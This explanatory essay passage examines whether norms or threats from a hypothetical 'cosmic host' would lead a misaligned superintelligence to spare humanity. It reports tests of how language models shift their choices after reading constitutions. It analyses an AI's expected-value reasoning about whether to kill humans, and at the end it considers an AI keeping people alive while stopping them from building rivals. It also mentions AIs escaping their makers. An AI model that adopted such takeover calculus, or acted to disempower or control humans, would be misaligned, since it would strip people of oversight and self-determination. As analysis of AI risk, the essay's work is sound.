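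The host might still not welcome every superintelligence. Bostrom thinks the host might want humans to solve alignment, because human wants are easier to satisfy than those of an AI that always wants more. Most people would much rather have the use of one galaxy for certain than a 1% chance of using 100. But if misaligned AIs usually end up with the same goal, and the host consists mostly of such AIs, it might prefer humans to fail at alignment.

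A host that valued humans only for building superintelligence would have little use for them afterwards. It might still protect them to reassure other species deciding whether to build superintelligence, if those species could work out that it would do so. But Bostrom's argument does not show that a host would act on this reason.

He adds that some selfish reasons for following the host's norms may depend on uncertainty that could later disappear, such as an AI's doubt about whether it is in a simulation.

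### Do advanced minds agree on norms?

A critic writing online in 2026 pointed out that Bostrom's proposal assumes advanced minds are rational in a similar sense, can coordinate, and have lasting preferences about places they do not control. It also assumes that those preferences give others a reason to comply and that an AI can discover them. Some civilisations might not care about distant places, or might shut down for billions of years until the universe is cold enough for more efficient computing. Others could be very good at achieving their goals without any idea of fairness, much as octopuses solve problems without anything like human morality.

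The critic also distinguishes norms from domination, in which the strong impose a rule because they easily can. The distinction matters for whether humans or AIs have a moral duty to obey, but much less for deterrence, because one dominant neighbour that protected the weak could deter an AI even if no other civilisation agreed with it. The doubts about convergence are more damaging to the hope that an AI could work out what unseen civilisations want.

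The follow-up, *ECL pilled models write constitutions for ASI*, tested how today's language models respond to the idea of a host. Language models wrote 30 stories based on science fiction, fantasy and indigenous myths, each ending with a choice between human welfare, reducing suffering and following the host's preferences. The models under test answered once without special instructions and again after reading a constitution, a long statement of the principles an AI should follow. The constitutions combined amendments from six ethical viewpoints, and different versions put the chance that the host exists at 10% or 90%.

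The table shows how the 90% version changed the answers of three models made by Anthropic, in percentage points.

| Model | Human welfare | Reducing suffering | The host's preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −18 | +15 | +4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −14 | +5 | +10 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −3 | 0 | +3 |

Google's Gemini 3 Pro was easier to influence. It chose the host's preferences in 18% of cases without a constitution and 35% with the 90% version, while the 10% version lowered the figure by 15 points. A more abstract constitution, with an instruction to choose policies that would suit all agents who reason alike and no mention of aliens, simulations or human welfare, raised the figure by 25 points. Google retired the model in March 2026. The figure for its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, moved by 12 points with the 90% constitution and 26 with the abstract one. OpenAI's models mostly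 chose to reduce suffering.

The 90% constitution sometimes led models to choose against the host. In one story, a machine useful for cosmic coordination relied on the suffering of trillions of simulated beings. Several models chose to keep it running when they had no constitution but to end the suffering after reading this one, because it gave priority to preventing severe harm.

The same document did not move these models in similar directions, though one might expect it to if reasoning alone led minds to the same cosmic norms. But this is weak evidence about superintelligences. Most tests involved only three runs, nobody retrained the models on the constitutions, and the models may have been repeating familiar ideas without thinking them through. The tests also treated human welfare and the host's preferences as rival answers, so they cannot show whether a real host would protect humans.

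### Whom would the norms protect?

A norm against exploiting the weak might not favour humans. Humans are the stronger party for now, because they can copy, alter and delete AIs. If those AIs have interests that matter, a civilisation with such a norm might object to what humans do to them before it objected to anything an AI did to humans. A host made up of AIs that had escaped their makers might be especially likely to take this view.

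The critic proposes norms that very different civilisations might share: keeping their beliefs accurate, giving some weight to every being that can be harmed, making it a priority to prevent extreme suffering, cooperating with agents whose decisions are linked to theirs, and avoiding irreversible losses. Killing all humans would seem to break the norms about harm and irreversible loss, although an AI that kept detailed records might claim that the loss was reversible.

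Norms that give every being equal weight could protect humans even if they were hugely outnumbered. Among a billion billion digital minds, eight billion people would be entitled to about eight billionths of all resources, which is more than the AI would give up by leaving Earth intact. But the norms might cover only those with the power to negotiate, in which case they would protect neither humans nor weak AIs.

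### When punishers disagree

Some civilisations might punish an AI for killing humans, and others might punish it for sparing them. Let P again be the chance of the first punishment, and Q the chance of the second. If P equals Q and the penalties are the same, the threats cancel out and the AI does what it would have done without them.

P and Q are unlikely to cancel exactly, and a slight imbalance is enough to sway the AI. If P is 1% and Q is 0.99%, the difference is one in 10,000. If punishment would take everything, that is 100,000 times what the AI would give up by leaving Earth intact. Even if the AI thinks there is a 60% chance that the difference favours humans and a 40% chance that it is just as large in the other direction, the expected difference is still 20,000 times what it would give up. But an equally slight imbalance the other way would give the AI a reason to kill humans,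 so their survival could depend on a comparison that nobody knows how to make.

Punishers who can observe each other have a reason to take the same side in a dispute. DeScioli and Kurzban (2012) argue that bystanders can reduce the losses from fighting if they all decide whom to support using the same public signal, such as what each side has done. Killing a defenceless species would be a clear signal if others could see it. But bystanders could also agree to support whoever was stronger, and civilisations that never observe each other could not coordinate in this way.

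Some people in experiments punish cooperators, but a distant civilisation that punished an AI for sparing humans would most likely do so because it feared those humans would build a dangerous rival. It would be acting to protect itself, so the AI could not make it back down by ignoring its threats.

But the AI might satisfy both sides. A civilisation that feared a rival would object to humans having advanced computers, while one that wanted to protect the weak would object mainly to humans being killed. If the AI left people alive but prevented them from building another superintelligence, it would remove most of the reason to punish it for sparing them. A civilisation that also cared about human freedom would not be satisfied, but for most of the likely punishers this would be a safer choice than killing everyone.
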